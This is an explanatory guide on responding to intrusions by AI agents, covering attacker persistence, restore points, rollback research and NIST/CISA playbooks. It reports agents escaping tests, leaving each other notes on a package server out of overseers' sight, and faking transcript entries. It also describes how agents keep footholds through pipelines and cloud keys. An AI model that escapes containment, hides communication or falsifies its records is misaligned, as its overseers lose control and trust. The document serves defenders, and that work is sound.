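| Container restart policies | The system restarts the intruder's container whenever it stops |
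| Cloud identities | The intruder logs in with an account or role of their own |
| Build pipelines | The next software release reinstalls the intruder's code |

People could set up all of this too, but Unit 42 argues that agents make it easier to maintain and test so many arrangements in parallel.

The attacker also used the stolen cloud keys to run requests on the company's AI services. This made the company pay for the computing and hid the agents' traffic among its normal AI use. But it also meant the defenders could disable those keys to cut off any agent that relied on the company's services, at least until the attacker switched to another model.

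The attacker's agents also tried to plant back doors in the company's Terraform files, which software uses to build the company's cloud systems automatically. The repository's branch protection, which blocks changes that don't meet its rules, stopped them. If they had succeeded, the company could have deleted every compromised machine and then rebuilt the back doors from its own files.

### Ten hours and two weeks

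Unit 42 reports that the attack took less than ten hours and that human operators would normally have needed around two weeks, but it doesn't explain how it arrived at the second number. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* (2026) correctly calls the two-week figure Palo Alto's estimate, since nobody timed a human team on the same network.

The speed-up depends on what "two weeks" means. Fourteen full days are 336 hours, about 34 times as long as the attack. Ten eight-hour working days are 80 hours, 8 times as long. Unit 42 also compares the impact with the work of "multiple red teams", groups that companies hire to test their defenses by attacking them. If that means three teams working 80 hours each, the ratio is 24. The report supports the claim that the attack was fast, but it doesn't support any particular ratio.

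Cornelißen (2026), in *Zehn Stunden, fünf Agenten, kein Zero-Day*, compared the report with its first version and found other reasons for caution. The report doesn't give times for the individual stages, so it's unclear how long defenders had between, for example, the first stolen token and the theft of the administrator credentials. Its diagram also shows five kinds of agent working under a person, who set the goals, judged which paths had worked and resumed blocked tasks. It was the attacker who claimed, during the ransom negotiations, to have used frontier models and special attack software. Unit 42 did observe signs of AI use itself, including parallel calls to several AI agents and structured files for passing information between them, so AI involvement seems likely.

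Unit 42 corrected "ransomware attack" to "ransom attack" the day after publication, but several news outlets kept "ransomware". Cornelißen found no mention of encryption in the report. The difference matters for recovery because a company with good backups can restore encrypted files without paying, but backups don't help against a threat to publish stolen files.

*Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a similar comparison by another security company, Sygnia, which found that AI had cut a lone attacker's weeks-long attack to 72 hours. Here too, the slower attack is hypothetical.

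### Removing them together

An attacker with several ways back in can use one to restore another. For example, a serverless function might run every ten minutes and add the attacker's SSH key to a server if the key is missing, and the build pipeline might reinstall that function with each software release.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | Responders delete the SSH key |
| 10:10 | The function adds it again |
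| 10:15 | Responders find and delete the function |
| 10:20 | Responders delete the SSH key again |
| 10:30 | A programmer's routine release reinstalls the function |
| 10:40 | The function adds the key |

After 40 minutes the attacker has everything back without any agent acting. To prevent this, responders would have had to start at the source, here the pipeline, as with the chains of credentials described earlier. But they rarely know at the start which arrangement restores which.

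Unit 42 proposes synchronized containment, in which automated playbooks revoke credentials, end login sessions, freeze build pipelines and isolate cloud accounts at the same time. These steps stop the attacker's arrangements from working but don't remove them, so responders can then look for them and delete them in any order.

Freezing whole categories also helps against changes that nobody has found yet. If the company stops every pipeline, it doesn't need to know which one the attacker changed. But it then can't release software, including urgent fixes, until it has checked the pipelines.

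The freeze has to last until the slowest revocation has taken effect. Unit 42, which sells incident response, recommends synchronized containment but doesn't report whether the victim used it or how long the clean-up took. Still, the reasoning doesn't depend on this one case.

### Choosing a restore point

A snapshot is a copy of a system's state at one moment. Suppose the retailer takes one of both clusters every midnight.

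| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 00:00 | Snapshot A |
| Monday 15:00 | The agent enters the invoice cluster |
| Tuesday 00:00 | Snapshot B |
| Tuesday 10:00 | The agent enters the customer cluster and creates its administrator account |
| Wednesday 00:00 | Snapshot C |
| Wednesday 09:00 | The retailer cuts the agent off |

If the retailer restores snapshot C, it will lose only nine hours of business records, but the snapshot contains the administrator account and anything the agent left in the invoice cluster. Snapshot B has no administrator account but may still have the foothold in the invoice cluster. Only snapshot A predates the agent's entry. Restoring it would lose 57 hours of records and bring back the flaw in the upload page and the credentials that the agent copied. If the retailer reconnects the restored system to the internet unchanged, the agent can get in the same way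 it did on Monday.

The retailer therefore has to restore snapshot A on an isolated network, fix the upload page and replace the credentials before reconnecting the restored system. It should also check that its earlier revocations are still in effect, because restoring Monday's list of accounts would reactivate any account it disabled on Wednesday.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from HashiCorp Vault, a program for storing secrets. A user reported that a single-use token reappeared in the database after a restore and that nobody could revoke it.

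The time of entry is also uncertain, because the first trace investigators find may not be the agent's first action. The retailer should therefore choose a snapshot from before the earliest time the agent could have entered. If the retailer's logs go back only to Monday noon, it can't rule out an entry on Sunday, and snapshot A may not be clean either.

A snapshot can be free of footholds and still be unsafe. At Hugging Face, agents obtained a worker's secrets more than eleven hours before they ran a command on it. A snapshot taken during those hours would have shown a clean worker, but the agents already had its credentials.

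The two clusters don't need the same restore point. The agent didn't reach the customer cluster until Tuesday, so the retailer could restore that cluster from snapshot B and keep an extra day of orders. But the customer database would then contain Monday's orders while the invoice cluster had no record of them, and staff would have to reconcile the two.

The retailer can lose less by treating programs and data differently. It installs the programs from clean sources and copies the invoices from snapshot C after checking them. The check has to cover altered bank details as well as harmful files. If the agent was a hijacked assistant, the retailer also has to look for planted instructions, which would be ordinary text in an ordinary field.

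### Undoing only the intruder's changes

Researchers have long looked for a way to remove an intruder's changes without losing everybody else's. In 2010 Kim, Wang and colleagues, in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, presented Retro, a system that repairs a single desktop or server. It works in three steps:

1. During normal operation, Retro records which actions affected which files and programs.
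2. After an intrusion, it rolls back the direct effects of the intruder's actions.
3. It then runs again the legitimate actions that those effects had influenced.

Suppose an agent lowers a price in the retailer's catalogue, and a program then calculates twenty invoices from it. Restoring only the price would leave the invoices wrong. A system like Retro would restore the price and recalculate the invoices without changing the day's other work. If the retailer had already sent the invoices, it would still have to write to those customers.

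Kim and colleagues measured that this precision added 35 to 127% to running time and produced 4 to 150 GB of logs a day, depending on the workload. The lower figures came from a busy website for submitting conference papers. A later dissertation on Retro, *Automatic intrusion recovery with system-wide history*, estimates that recovering manually instead takes days or weeks and still can't guarantee that every trace is gone.

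Waghmare and Sufi tested a much simpler form of selective undo. An agent edited a text file, and in some cases a person edited it afterwards. Restoring the whole file from a snapshot erased the person's work in all eight of those cases. A three-way merge, which compares the original with both later versions, removed only the agent's edit in the four cases where the edits were in separate paragraphs. In the other four, where both edits affected the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. Eight small cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that restoring a file exactly to its old state can destroy work someone else has done since.

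### Rolling back an agent's own work

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies these ideas to a company's own agents. It proposes letting an agent act first and having a person check the result, provided that the person can undo it. For databases, it offers two ways to undo a change. In versioning, the database holds the change open until the user accepts it, which makes the undo reliable but slows other work. In reversal, a language model writes a second command to cancel the first, which lets other users continue, but the second command may go wrong. Nobody can recall an email once a short time has passed, so for actions like this *GoEX* limits the possible damage by restricting what the agent may access.

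*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer covered undoing effects on outside systems.

One approach is to hold those effects back. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes an agent's file changes in a temporary copy, queues its outgoing messages, and checks the whole task before releasing anything. Without it, an agent carried out the harmful step in all 45 risky test tasks. Existing types of defence stopped 14 of them in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers built the tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon is designed to catch, so it would probably do worse against other risks.

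Cordon's rollback took a median of 4 milliseconds, and the agent could resume its work correctly in all 15 trials. Restoring the files with Git, the usual tool for tracking changes to code, left a median of 73 differences, and the agent could not resume correctly in any trial. Git ignores files that nobody has added to tracking, and an intruder's files are likely to be among them.

Another approach is to let the effects happen and record how to reverse them. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's files and running programs locally. Before the agent changes a database elsewhere, the system stores the old rows so that a rollback can write them back in reverse order. This made system and database administration tasks take 1 to 3% longer. The system rejects requests it has no way to reverse, and it assumes that nobody else is changing the same data.

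After a rollback, Planarian leaves the earlier conversation in place and tells the agent what it tried before. This helps an agent that made an honest mistake. But if a planted instruction caused the trouble, it may still be in that conversation. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore requires a complete rollback to cover the agent's session history and permanent memory as well as its files.

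A rollback can also do new harm. Zheng and colleagues had an agent transfer money, crashed it after the payment and restored it to a point before the payment. The restored agent had no record of the payment, so it made the transfer again. It used a new reference number, so the bank's duplicate check missed it. The second payment went through in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. In two further trials, a restored agent was able to reuse a single-use approval because the service checked the signature but didn't record that the approval had been used. The researchers propose a filter against both problems but have not yet built it.

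All these systems work only if somebody installs them around the agent beforehand. Criminals have no reason to do that, so the target of an outside attack can't use these systems to reverse the intruder's actions. They are more useful when a company's own agent is hijacked or strays, as long as the agent stays inside the system that records it. Chen and colleagues note that their guarantees don't cover tools whose effects Cordon can't observe. Cordon also can't observe what an agent does with stolen keys after escaping from its container.

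### When to rebuild

Undoing only the agent's changes requires a reliable record of them. An agent with full control of a machine can alter that record and the tools responders would use to inspect the machine. Rebuilding from a clean copy is safer because it removes changes that nobody has found.

The advantage of rebuilding grows with the number of machines. Suppose the agent has hidden one way to regain access on each of 20 machines, and a careful inspection has a 95% chance of finding each one. The chance of finding all 20 is only about 36%. Responders who rebuild all the machines don't have to find any of the hidden access.

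Rebuilt systems can still be compromised if the agent altered the sources used to build them. Responders need to compare the container images, the pipeline and files such as Terraform's with copies that the agent could not have changed. They also have to keep leftover signing material and old keys out of the new systems, as OpenAI's experience in July showed.

The retailer can't rebuild its data from a clean source, because customers' orders exist nowhere else. It makes sense to rebuild every machine on which the agent had administrator rights, and everything those machines could change, but to use selective undo for business data. If the agent changed a single setting in a system it never controlled, restoring the old value is enough, provided outside logs confirm what happened.

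### What to save first

Rebuilding a machine destroys the evidence on it, which responders need to work out when the agent got in and which credentials it stole. Once the machine is off the network, they should save that evidence before rebuilding, starting with whatever would disappear soonest.

1. **Memory, running programs and open connections.** These vanish when the machine stops.
2. **Short-lived cloud resources**, such as containers and the code of serverless functions.
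3. **The intruder's persistence arrangements**, including their creation times and the account that created them. Deleting an SSH key without noting when it appeared may remove the best clue to the time of entry.
4. **Logs that will soon expire**, especially those of cloud, login and AI services.
5. **Disks**, which keep their contents while the machine is off.

If the company operates the agent or provides its model, it should also save the agent's instructions, its memory and the record of its run, because running the agent again may not reproduce what it did. Zheng and colleagues explain that small rounding differences can make a model produce different text even at its most predictable setting. In the Unit 42 case, the victim's own AI services may have recorded some of the attacker's requests, if the company had been logging them.

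Logs should go to a separate system as soon as a machine writes them. An agent with administrator rights can delete the logs on its own host, and restoring Monday's snapshot would erase Tuesday's logs even if the agent hadn't touched them. The sending machine should be able to add entries but not change or delete them. The log system needs its own administrators and its own credentials, and those credentials should be kept out of the shared secret store. For a company's own agents, *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* likewise places the control and audit logs outside every store the agent can read or write.

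An outside log can still contain false entries, because a machine under the agent's control can send it anything. But the agent can't rewrite entries that arrived before it took over the machine, and those entries show how it got in. Responders can check later entries against records from other systems, such as the cloud provider's list of requests.

The logs also have to go back as far as the initial entry. Mandiant's median time to detection is 14 days, so a company that deletes its logs after two weeks would have lost the record of the entry in about half of such cases, and would have to guess which restore point to use.

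## Do existing incident-response playbooks still work?

A playbook is a prepared sequence of decisions and actions for one type of incident, such as a stolen password or an infected laptop. Most companies wrote theirs with human intruders in mind. The technical steps mostly still work against an AI agent, though many companies would carry them out too slowly. The playbooks have larger gaps in how people should coordinate, for example when the intruder turns out to be another company's experiment and nobody knows who should call whom.

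### The standard cycle

Many playbooks follow Special Publication 800-61, the incident-response guide from NIST, the US standards agency. The 2012 edition described a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident review. NIST published Revision 3 in April 2025 and organised it around the six functions of its general Cybersecurity Framework instead.

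| Function | What the company does | Older phase |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, roles and acceptable risks | Preparation |
| Identify | Lists its systems and their risks, and applies lessons from incidents | Preparation and review |
| Protect | Limits access, secures systems and makes backups | Preparation |
| Detect | Finds and analyses possible attacks | Detection and analysis |
| Respond | Investigates, reports, contains and eradicates the incident | Analysis, containment and eradication |
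| Recover | Restores systems and keeps people informed | Recovery |

In the old incident-response cycle, the review came last. Under Revision 3, staff share lessons as soon as they learn them, because recovery can take weeks. This suits incidents involving fast agents. In the July incident, for example, a review at the end would have come too late for OpenAI's leaders to learn about the agents' message board before they approved the restart.

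Revision 3 leaves detailed procedures to each company and sets no deadlines in minutes, so a company can follow it and still take ten hours to revoke a credential.

### Preparation and detection

The usual preparations, such as listing systems, limiting permissions and testing backups, help against any intruder. The difference is how quickly a company has to be able to use them. SANS, an institute that trains security staff, drew up nine readiness questions from a debrief that the company attacked in July gave to security leaders. (SANS doesn't name the company, but the details match Hugging Face.)

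A company can answer several of these questions by measuring how long tasks take. For example, staff can pick a program's account at random and time how long it takes to find out what the account did in the last 90 days and what it can reach. If that takes two days, they will struggle to list the stolen credentials during an intrusion. The company can also work out how long it would take to replace every credential, and check when it last did so for real.

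Most detection signals still work too. CISA advises defenders to look for bursts of activity, disabled security tools and outgoing traffic that is unusual for the system. Ordinary monitoring software can detect all three. However, a rule that looks for bursts could have missed the reconnaissance of 10 July, when the recovered logs show less than one action a minute. SANS therefore recommends severity rules that page someone about a slow attack along several paths, even if no single event is critical.

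Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, considers the detection measures in frameworks such as SP 800-61 inadequate for AI, because staff may be unable to observe why a system made a decision or to control it when it misbehaves. Staff who can't tell how far an incident extends may suspend far more than they need to. This is mainly a problem for operators. Hugging Face could lock the agents out without knowing why they were targeting its data, whereas OpenAI had to work out which of its many runs to stop.

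### Containment and eradication

The basic containment measures are still isolating machines and revoking credentials, but responders need to get permission for them faster, and the playbooks need to work together.

Companies often have a separate playbook for each type of incident. CISA asks them to rehearse playbooks for attacks on public-facing systems, compromised identities, abuse of a program's permissions, and exposed secrets. An agent can cause all four in one night. Suppose the retailer's identity team follows its playbook and issues new credentials at 10:00, while the server team follows another and isolates the compromised host at 10:30. The agent then has half an hour to read the new credentials. Both teams act correctly, but nobody has the authority to decide which step comes first.

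One person should therefore decide the order of work across all the playbooks. Few teams may have practised this. In its readiness questions, SANS asks whether the company has rehearsed for two or more severe incidents in the same week.

Eradication still means removing every way back in, but responders may have less time to look for each one. SANS notes that when the attacker is automated, responders sometimes have to rebuild systems instead of investigating them, and that the company in the debrief rebuilt about a third of its environment. Rebuilding is quick only if the company can recreate its systems from code it trusts.

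An operator also has to look for things an ordinary playbook doesn't cover. NIST, NSA and CISA ask operators to pay particular attention to channels through which an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model without monitoring. If an agent had used one to set up a second agent, deleting the original agent's container would leave the second one running elsewhere.

### Recovery and review

The target recovers largely as usual, by restoring clean systems, closing the entry route and watching for the intruder's return. The operator also has to decide whether to let the agent run again, a decision the standard cycle doesn't include. A repaired server normally goes back into service once it is clean. OpenAI's server was clean in early July, but the agents using it hadn't changed.

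Reviews also have to start earlier. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control near-miss" as an event that stops short of a control incident but presents a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. In May, a month before agents took over the package server, OpenAI staff noticed that agents were leaving each other notes and using the server to fetch material from the internet. Under the agencies' definitions, somebody should have assessed this activity then as at least a near-miss, but a playbook that begins with a confirmed break-in has no step for doing so.

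### The ten October practices

*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the agencies published their practices on 16 October, after OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others disclosed that summer that their models had escaped from tests and hacked real organisations. The practices are voluntary and refer to "SI agents" because the US government now prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI.

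| Stage | Practice |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls |
| Prepare | 2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity |
| Detect | 4. Check and secure the monitors themselves |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence |
| Respond | 6. Stop the unwanted activity and limit its effects |
| Recover | 7. Check and improve containment before agents run again |
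| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties |
| Report | 9. Notify the government |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly |

The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. NIST, NSA and CISA add that the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. The retailer would therefore find some of them useful for its own office assistant, but they aren't written mainly for companies responding to a break-in by somebody else's agent.

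Practice 6, on shutting agents down, depends heavily on preparation. The agencies ask operators to write a control policy that sets a response to each defined scenario, and to build software that enforces it automatically. For example, the policy could require an immediate stop whenever an agent creates an administrator account, so that staff don't have to decide during the incident. The agencies also want operators to score the severity of incidents, but they list these scores among the areas for future work. For now, two companies could score the same breakout differently and respond at different speeds.

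According to Johnson, the guidance also calls for executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after staff have told them the risks. This makes sense for restarts, but it could delay pauses if staff read it as a requirement to find an executive first. A sensible policy would let the on-call team stop a run and then inform the executive, who would decide whether and when it resumes.

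Practice 7 would have been the most useful in July. Three attempts to get out through OpenAI's rebuilt server failed on 6 July, which may have looked like successful verification, but new runs found another route two days later.

A short trial can give false confidence because it includes so few runs. Suppose the agent breaks out in one run in 1,000. A trial of ten runs would then show no break-outs 99% of the time, while 20,000 runs after the restart would produce about 20. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the operator would need about 3,000 trial runs, held somewhere a break-out could do no harm. NIST, NSA and CISA likewise recommend testing controls beforehand with both people and AI systems, but using AI systems only where actions outside the permitted scope couldn't harm critical systems.

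The agencies also tell operators to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, which is a stricter assumption than most companies make about their own software. Fixing the known misconfiguration isn't enough if the operator expects the agent to find another.

### The December guidance for targets

For targets, the main new document is CISA's 30 November alert on criminals' use of agent frameworks. News coverage in early December discussed it alongside Countershift, a six-step FBI programme that the bureau's director announced on 1 December (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*).

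The alert briefly advises organisations to name people who may carry out pre-approved, tested containment steps, and to practise saving evidence quickly, including disk images, copies of memory and the diagnostic files that equipment makers ask for. It sets no target time, so a company could follow all of this advice and still be slow. Its main contribution is to have organisations settle questions of permission before an incident.

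Deciding what to approve is the difficult part. Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos gave Zurier the example of a small water utility, where whoever gets an alert at 2 a.m. may have to work out what they can disconnect without stopping the water supply. Thomas wants the government to fund monitoring that small operators can share, and to warn a fourth company when it has seen the same attack at three others.

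All five experts Zurier quotes work for security companies, and they disagree about the remedy. John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, advises organisations to hire more staff now. Roy Katmor, head of the identity company Orchid Security, doesn't think hiring can keep up and wants public money for automated defences. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security, which sells password and access management, warns against putting defensive AI on top of poor basic security and recommends controlling identities first. Each recommendation suits the business of the person making it, but they are compatible. The retailer needs both software that can suspend a token in seconds and someone awake who can decide about the customer database.

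### Do the old playbooks transfer?

Sophos, another security company, makes the strongest claim that existing practice carries over to AI agents. In *When the "attacker" is an AI agent*, McKerchar argues that the July agents used familiar methods and that the same signals catch human and AI intruders. He writes that the attack was loud and that existing detections caught it. That is correct, but the agents had been running commands on Hugging Face's machines for more than a day before anyone reacted, so the old problem of people not acting on signals remained.

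McKerchar also expects agents to struggle with stealth, because there is no public collection of stealth techniques to train on and their training doesn't reward going unnoticed. Evidence from his own company, Sophos, suggests that this advantage for defenders may not last, since someone can give agents the tools and a reason to hide. Sophos found an attacker using a dozen AI agents to test ways around security software, and within days the agents had produced nearly 80 modules covering more than 70 techniques. Some of the July agents also faked entries in their transcripts.

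When asked in the debrief that SANS describes, the defenders mostly agreed that their response had been the standard playbook, only faster. Their account is better evidence than a vendor's opinion because they did the work, although they were judging their own performance. SANS then uses it to promote courses in the skills concerned. SANS also estimates, from its own analysis of research by MIT and two security companies, that AI attacks are about 47 times as fast as the human benchmark for privilege escalation and lateral movement. At that rate, a human intruder's day of work would take half an hour. The July agents were far slower than that in places, taking more than eleven hours to get from the first leaked secrets to the first command on a worker.

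OpenAI takes a different view in its technical report on the July incident, writing that agent behaviour doesn't always fit existing categories of safety or security. The notes on the package server are an example. A security team looks for intruders, but the agents were allowed to use the server. A safety team might look for harmful answers, but the notes weren't answers to anybody. Each team could reasonably have thought the other was responsible.

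OpenAI's revised response plan is meant to close this gap with a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, regardless of category, and clear rules on who may pause or restart a run. The list will work best for behaviour OpenAI has already seen. To cover other behaviour, the company could add a rule that anyone may escalate agent behaviour that nobody can explain.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because McKerchar and the defenders are mostly describing a target's work and OpenAI is describing an operator's. The old playbooks transfer well to a target, which still has to remove an intruder, but poorly to an operator, which has to supervise an agent that it started, that has legitimate access, and that it probably wants to start again.

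Another objection, raised by Parnes (2026) in the TechRadar opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, is that the October practices leave victims "dangerously exposed". Practice 8 does cover coordination with affected parties, and the agencies ask operators to set up channels for outsiders to report incidents, but all of this tells the operator what to do. CISA's alert addresses targets, but it is about criminals. A target attacked by a research agent, as Hugging Face was, has to put together its own instructions from two documents written for other situations.

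### Finding and working with the operator

Standard playbooks include a step for calling the police, but rarely one for calling an AI company whose agent may have escaped. SANS asks whether a company's plan covers a break-in caused by a vendor's internal test, including who to call, what to request and what the company owes its own customers.

The target often doesn't know which vendor to call, but it can send one short notice to the leading AI developers and to the host of the system the attack was launched from. The notice would list the attack times, source addresses and any names of tests or internal servers found in the traces, but no working credentials. Hugging Face found the name of OpenAI's package server during its own investigation, so a routine exchange of such notices might have put the two companies in touch before the intrusion of 19 July.

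Once they are in contact, each side has information that the other needs.

| The operator can provide | The target can provide |
|---|---|
| Confirmation that the runs have stopped, and how it checked | The times at which it cut access |
| Every credential and file in the agents' records | The accounts and machines on which it found traces |
| Places where the agents stored data or left tools | Addresses and commands that the operator can search for |
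| Other runs that had access to the same material | Failed logins since the cut, which may reveal a run the operator missed |

The operator should stop its runs at once, without waiting for an agreement, but keep the records. The two companies may also have opposing legal interests, since the target may want compensation. They can reduce the delay by letting their technical staff exchange this list immediately and leaving questions of fault for later. The target should call the operator back on a published number before sharing anything, because an attacker could pose as a helpful AI company to find out what the responders know.

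Incidents without a malicious attacker also disrupt the usual order of investigation. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) called for emergency plans for AI systems that human oversight fails to constrain. Such an incident needn't involve hacking. NIST, NSA and CISA mention agents that move physical equipment, contact outsiders or carry out financial transactions without permission. A security team may not be the right one to handle an unauthorised payment, so the playbook also has to name someone in finance.

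*The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026), an exercise by the consultancy Synergetic Solutions, shows how little the cause matters at first. At a fictional company of 35 people, an AI agent that answers support tickets starts changing the records of customers whom the ticket didn't mention, and 19 customers are affected. The agent may be broken, an outsider may have its credential, or a customer may have tricked it with the text of a ticket. The credential works for every customer's data and should have expired after 90 days, but nobody had added it to the list for replacement. Suspending the credential is the right first step under all three explanations, and the team can investigate the cause afterwards.

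### A forensic model in reserve

In July, commercial models refused to analyse the attack logs, so Hugging Face switched to an open model on its own machines. The most common theme in the debrief was whether every company now needs such a model. SANS recommends that most companies rent computing capacity instead of buying it, get approval for the arrangement in advance, and connect it through simple software that works with any model. For the analysis, SANS suggests Protocol SIFT, a free framework that lets AI agents use more than 200 forensic tools, though it is still a proof of concept.

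Renting is cheaper, but the attack logs may contain stolen passwords, which would then go to another company during an intrusion. A company that rents should at least remove recognisable secrets from the logs first, or choose a provider it already trusts with comparable data.

The reserve model needs testing too. The defenders acknowledged that they hadn't yet checked theirs for hidden behaviour. A simple test is to give the model logs from an old incident that the company already understands. If the model refuses to analyse them, or leaves out half the stolen credentials, the company finds out before it has to rely on the model in a real incident.

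### An exercise for the first hour

In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works for US intelligence agencies, runs 60-minute role-playing exercises about failures of fictional AI systems. That length also suits an exercise about the first hour of an intrusion. The following exercise is set at the retailer at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. Participants may use only the people and tools they would really have at that time, and some of the reports they get will be wrong.

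Before the exercise, the retailer decides who may do what without asking anyone. It names a person and a deputy for each role.

| Action | Who may order it |
|---|---|
| Suspend a single program's credential | On-call responder |
| Block the invoice cluster's traffic | On-call responder |
| Close the secret store and stop issuing tokens | Incident lead |
| Take the customer cluster offline | Head of customer systems, or the incident lead after five minutes without an answer |
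| Contact outside companies | Liaison officer |

The deputies and the five-minute rule matter a lot at night. Suppose each of three managers has a 70% chance of answering the phone in time. If all three have to agree, the responder has only a 34% chance of reaching them all, compared with a 97% chance of reaching at least one if any of them may decide.

The facilitator then reads out the news at the times below. The right-hand column is for the facilitator only.

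| Minute | News | Who decides | A good response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Someone has tried to log in with a decoy password in the invoice cluster | On-call responder | Start a five-minute check and call the incident lead at the same time |
| 5 | The attempt came from the host that runs the invoice program, and no employee is working on it | On-call responder | Block all the cluster's traffic except the responders' own, and suspend the invoice token without issuing a new one |
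| 10 | The deployment key was used in the customer cluster 20 minutes ago, from an unknown address | Head of customer systems | No answer, so call the deputy and start the five minutes |
| 15 | The deputy doesn't answer either | Incident lead | Take the customer cluster offline, revoke the deployment key and close the secret store |
| 20 | An unknown session is logged in to the staff chat | Incident lead | Move to a phone conference and stop discussing plans in the chat |
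| 25 | An old connection from the invoice host is still carrying data | On-call responder | End it from outside the host, measure again, and pause the machine to preserve its memory |
| 30 | The usual AI model refuses to analyse the logs | Incident lead | Switch to the reserve model |
| 35 | The logs mention an AI benchmark, and a colleague suggests that this is only a test | Liaison officer | Send the prepared notice to AI developers, and keep every block in place |
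| 45 | A caller claims to be the operator and asks which credentials the retailer has revoked | Liaison officer | Call back on a published number before answering |
| 50 | The head of sales wants the customer cluster back by breakfast | Incident lead | Refuse until staff have checked its accounts and replaced its credentials |
| 60 | The clock stops | Everyone | List what the agent could still do, and who will deal with each item |

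An observer records when each decision is made and when it would have taken effect. If staff decide after 5 minutes and need another 40 to carry out the decision, the response time is 45 minutes. To measure when a decision would take effect properly, the retailer can have staff suspend a test credential and block a test cluster during the exercise.

The retailer should repeat the exercise with different people absent. At least one run should be a false alarm, in which a new employee has found the decoy password and tried it out of curiosity. If every exercise simulates a real intrusion, staff will learn that cutting access is always right, and they won't practice restoring access quickly after a mistake.
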